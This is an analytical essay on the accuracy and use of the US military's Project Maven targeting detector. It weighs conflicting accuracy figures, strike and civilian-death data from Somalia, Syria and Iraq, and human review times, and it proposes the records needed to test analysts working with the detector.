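The earliest accuracy figures for Project Maven seem to contradict each other. A week after combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in Somalia, where it arrived the same month.

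Both could be true. If a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles but also marks 100 rocks and shadows as vehicles, its hit rate is 80%, but 56% of the objects it marks are not vehicles.

The special operators in Somalia disconnected the software. Manson told Hendrix that it judged each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and that it marked far too much. The Maven team sent someone who understood drone video to work with the analysts and help adjust the software. They had to decide, for instance, whether to mark people with a box or a blob, since a blob might cover a weapon on someone's shoulder. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human observers had seen. That is the kind of help a team needs from a detector, but one success can't show how often it happened.

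Accuracy also depended on the surroundings. In unfamiliar terrain, the first models were right less than 30% of the time and sometimes less than 10%, according to Manson's book, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms weren't ready for snow or tanks, and the Americans had companies retrain them overnight, Manson recalls in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

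In one published comparison, reported by Bloomberg in February 2024, analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the detector, Maven. What these figures imply about how much the two could gain from each other depends on what the corps counted.

If analysts and Maven make independent errors, the possible gain from combining them depends on what the figures measure. If the figures are scores on yes-or-no questions, with targets in half the images, a team would score 84.8% with optimal weighting, less than a point above the analysts alone, and 81% with equal weighting. If they are the shares of objects found, analysts would miss 16 of every 100 objects and Maven would find nearly ten of those, so analysts who checked its boxes perfectly would find almost 94. They would also have to reject Maven's false alarms, but the comparison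 doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

The detector has probably improved a good deal since then. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs this part of Maven, lists models that "meet or exceed" human detection among its achievements in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that the agency had also begun accrediting models for accuracy and reliability. Accreditation could supply the score for the machine alone, but the agency would still need to test analysts with and without the model.

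### Speed, volume and staff

Officials have released far more figures on output. The table adds two from Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* and GZERO Media (2026), and one from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system.

| Setting | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
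| Ukraine, from 2022 | Up to 267 possible targets passed to Ukrainian forces in a day | Output | Kraus |
| Army exercises, reported in 2024 | About 20 people matched a 2003 team of more than 2,000 | Staff | Probasco |
| NGA imagery analysts, undated | 40% more imagery sorted than in the previous year | Volume | Defense Daily |
| US forces, reported in May 2026 | 1,000 targets a day, or 5,000 with language models | Capacity | GZERO Media |
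| Iran, 2026 | 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Strikes | Harper |

None of these figures counts errors. The total for Iran doesn't distinguish missile launchers from decoys, or targets Maven found from those already on a list.

The staffing comparison is between exercises and a real war fought with sensors and networks two decades older. It also can't separate the effect of detection from that of the rest of the software. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, as saying that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Putting everything on one screen could save most of that gathering time without any AI.

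Journalists have also reported one Army goal as an achievement. Probasco wrote in 2024 that Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. By March 2026, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) and The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) described Maven as already capable of that rate. If a team of 20 did nothing else, and one person made each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

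### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars, which records civilian harm from military action, and The Intercept published an investigation into US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival. Drawing on Manson's reporting, Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, dates that arrival to December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces. Bot Mutiny gives the investigation's counts:

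| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before, compared with the actual increase of 54. The share of strikes that were harmful rose from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, but this could be chance. With counts this small, a difference of that size would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

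A larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The general who then led US special operations in Africa told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing a target "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. These changes could have increased the number of strikes and the deaths per strike even if AI had no effect.

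The new rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period combines about 15 months under strict rules with nine under loose ones. It would be fairer to compare only the nine months under loose rules with the two years after Maven arrived, though those nine months would contain few strikes. The arrival date is also a poor estimate of when anyone used the software, because the operators in Somalia disconnected it at first.

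Researchers can't avoid these problems by examining individual strikes, because the Pentagon rarely says which ones used AI. For example, The Intercept (2023) published an inquiry in which the Pentagon acknowledged that a 2018 strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child. To connect such deaths with Maven, an investigator would have to know whether Maven had marked the target and whether anyone had relied on the mark.

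Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair answer to people who claim it did. But the counts can't show that Maven increased harm either, and The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The article included no reply from the Pentagon.

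### A vehicle in Syria and a student in Iraq

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) also describes a strike in October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. It reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

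If this account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle. The disputed judgment was whether the people inside were a threat, which can't be determined from detecting the vehicle alone. A team can thus detect more and still harm more civilians if it doesn't identify people any better. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, and it isn't clear what else the commander knew.

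In a later case, the military couldn't say whether it had used AI. In February 2024 the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that the strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Asked in 2026 about his death, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those the technology officer had described.

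Airwars has read hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target. The Pentagon may hold records of that technology's role elsewhere, but if its investigators don't consult them, it can't learn from these cases whether its detector or its people made the mistake.

### How long people spend on each target

Someone who accepts every detection adds nothing to the team's accuracy. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. The clicks alone don't show whether this was automation bias, which also appears in experiments, or a sensible response to detections that were nearly always right.

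The best-known account of hasty review comes from Gaza. An Israeli intelligence source told The Guardian about Lavender, a system that at one stage listed 37,000 people as potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The source reported reviewing dozens of targets a day, spending 20 seconds on each, and having "zero added-value as a human". At 20 seconds per target, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours.

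The Israeli military told The Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be accurate, because a rule may require an examination without ensuring that it is careful. The 20-second figure is one anonymous person's description of one stage of the war, so it can't show what was typical.

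Twenty seconds may be plenty of time to see whether a yellow box contains a truck, but it is very little time to decide whether a person belongs to an armed group, because an analyst can't see that in a picture and has to work it out from several sources. Review times are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the analyst had to decide. Manson told Hendrix that the US military would have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target.

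### Records that would allow a real test

To find out whether Maven's users outperform both the detector and themselves working alone, the military would need four records for each case: the person's first judgment, the machine's output, the final decision and the truth as established later. The first judgment is probably the one it is least likely to have, because the box is usually on the screen from the start. The following invented results for 1,000 images show why it matters:

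| First judgment | Machine's output | Images | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 700 | 700 |
| Right | Wrong | 150 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 70 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 810 |

The analysts are right on 850 images before they see the detector's output and on 810 afterward, because the output leads them to abandon 100 correct judgments and correct only 60 wrong ones. The detector alone is right on 780, so without a record of their first judgments, the analysts would appear to be improving on the detector.

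The software could hide its boxes on a random sample of images until the analyst had marked them, so that analysts would have to record a first judgment only on those images. It should also save the model's version and confidence, the sensor, the weather and the time the analyst spent on each one, so the military could see where the team does badly.

Records of what was actually at each location are the hardest to obtain. Investigations usually follow strikes, so they can reveal false alarms that people accepted, but not targets that went undetected or that an analyst dismissed. To find those, the military would need to check a random sample of rejected detections and of images with no detection against later imagery or ground reports. The checkers shouldn't know how the analyst or the machine classified each image. Where targets are rare, the military could also plant images with known answers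 among the real ones.

Some of this may already exist. People have told Manson that the Maven Smart System could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data. Linking those tags to investigations of civilian harm would at least let Central Command say whether Maven had marked a target that the command struck. The Pentagon could then publish hit and false alarm rates for the team, the analysts alone and the detector alone, without revealing what any image showed.
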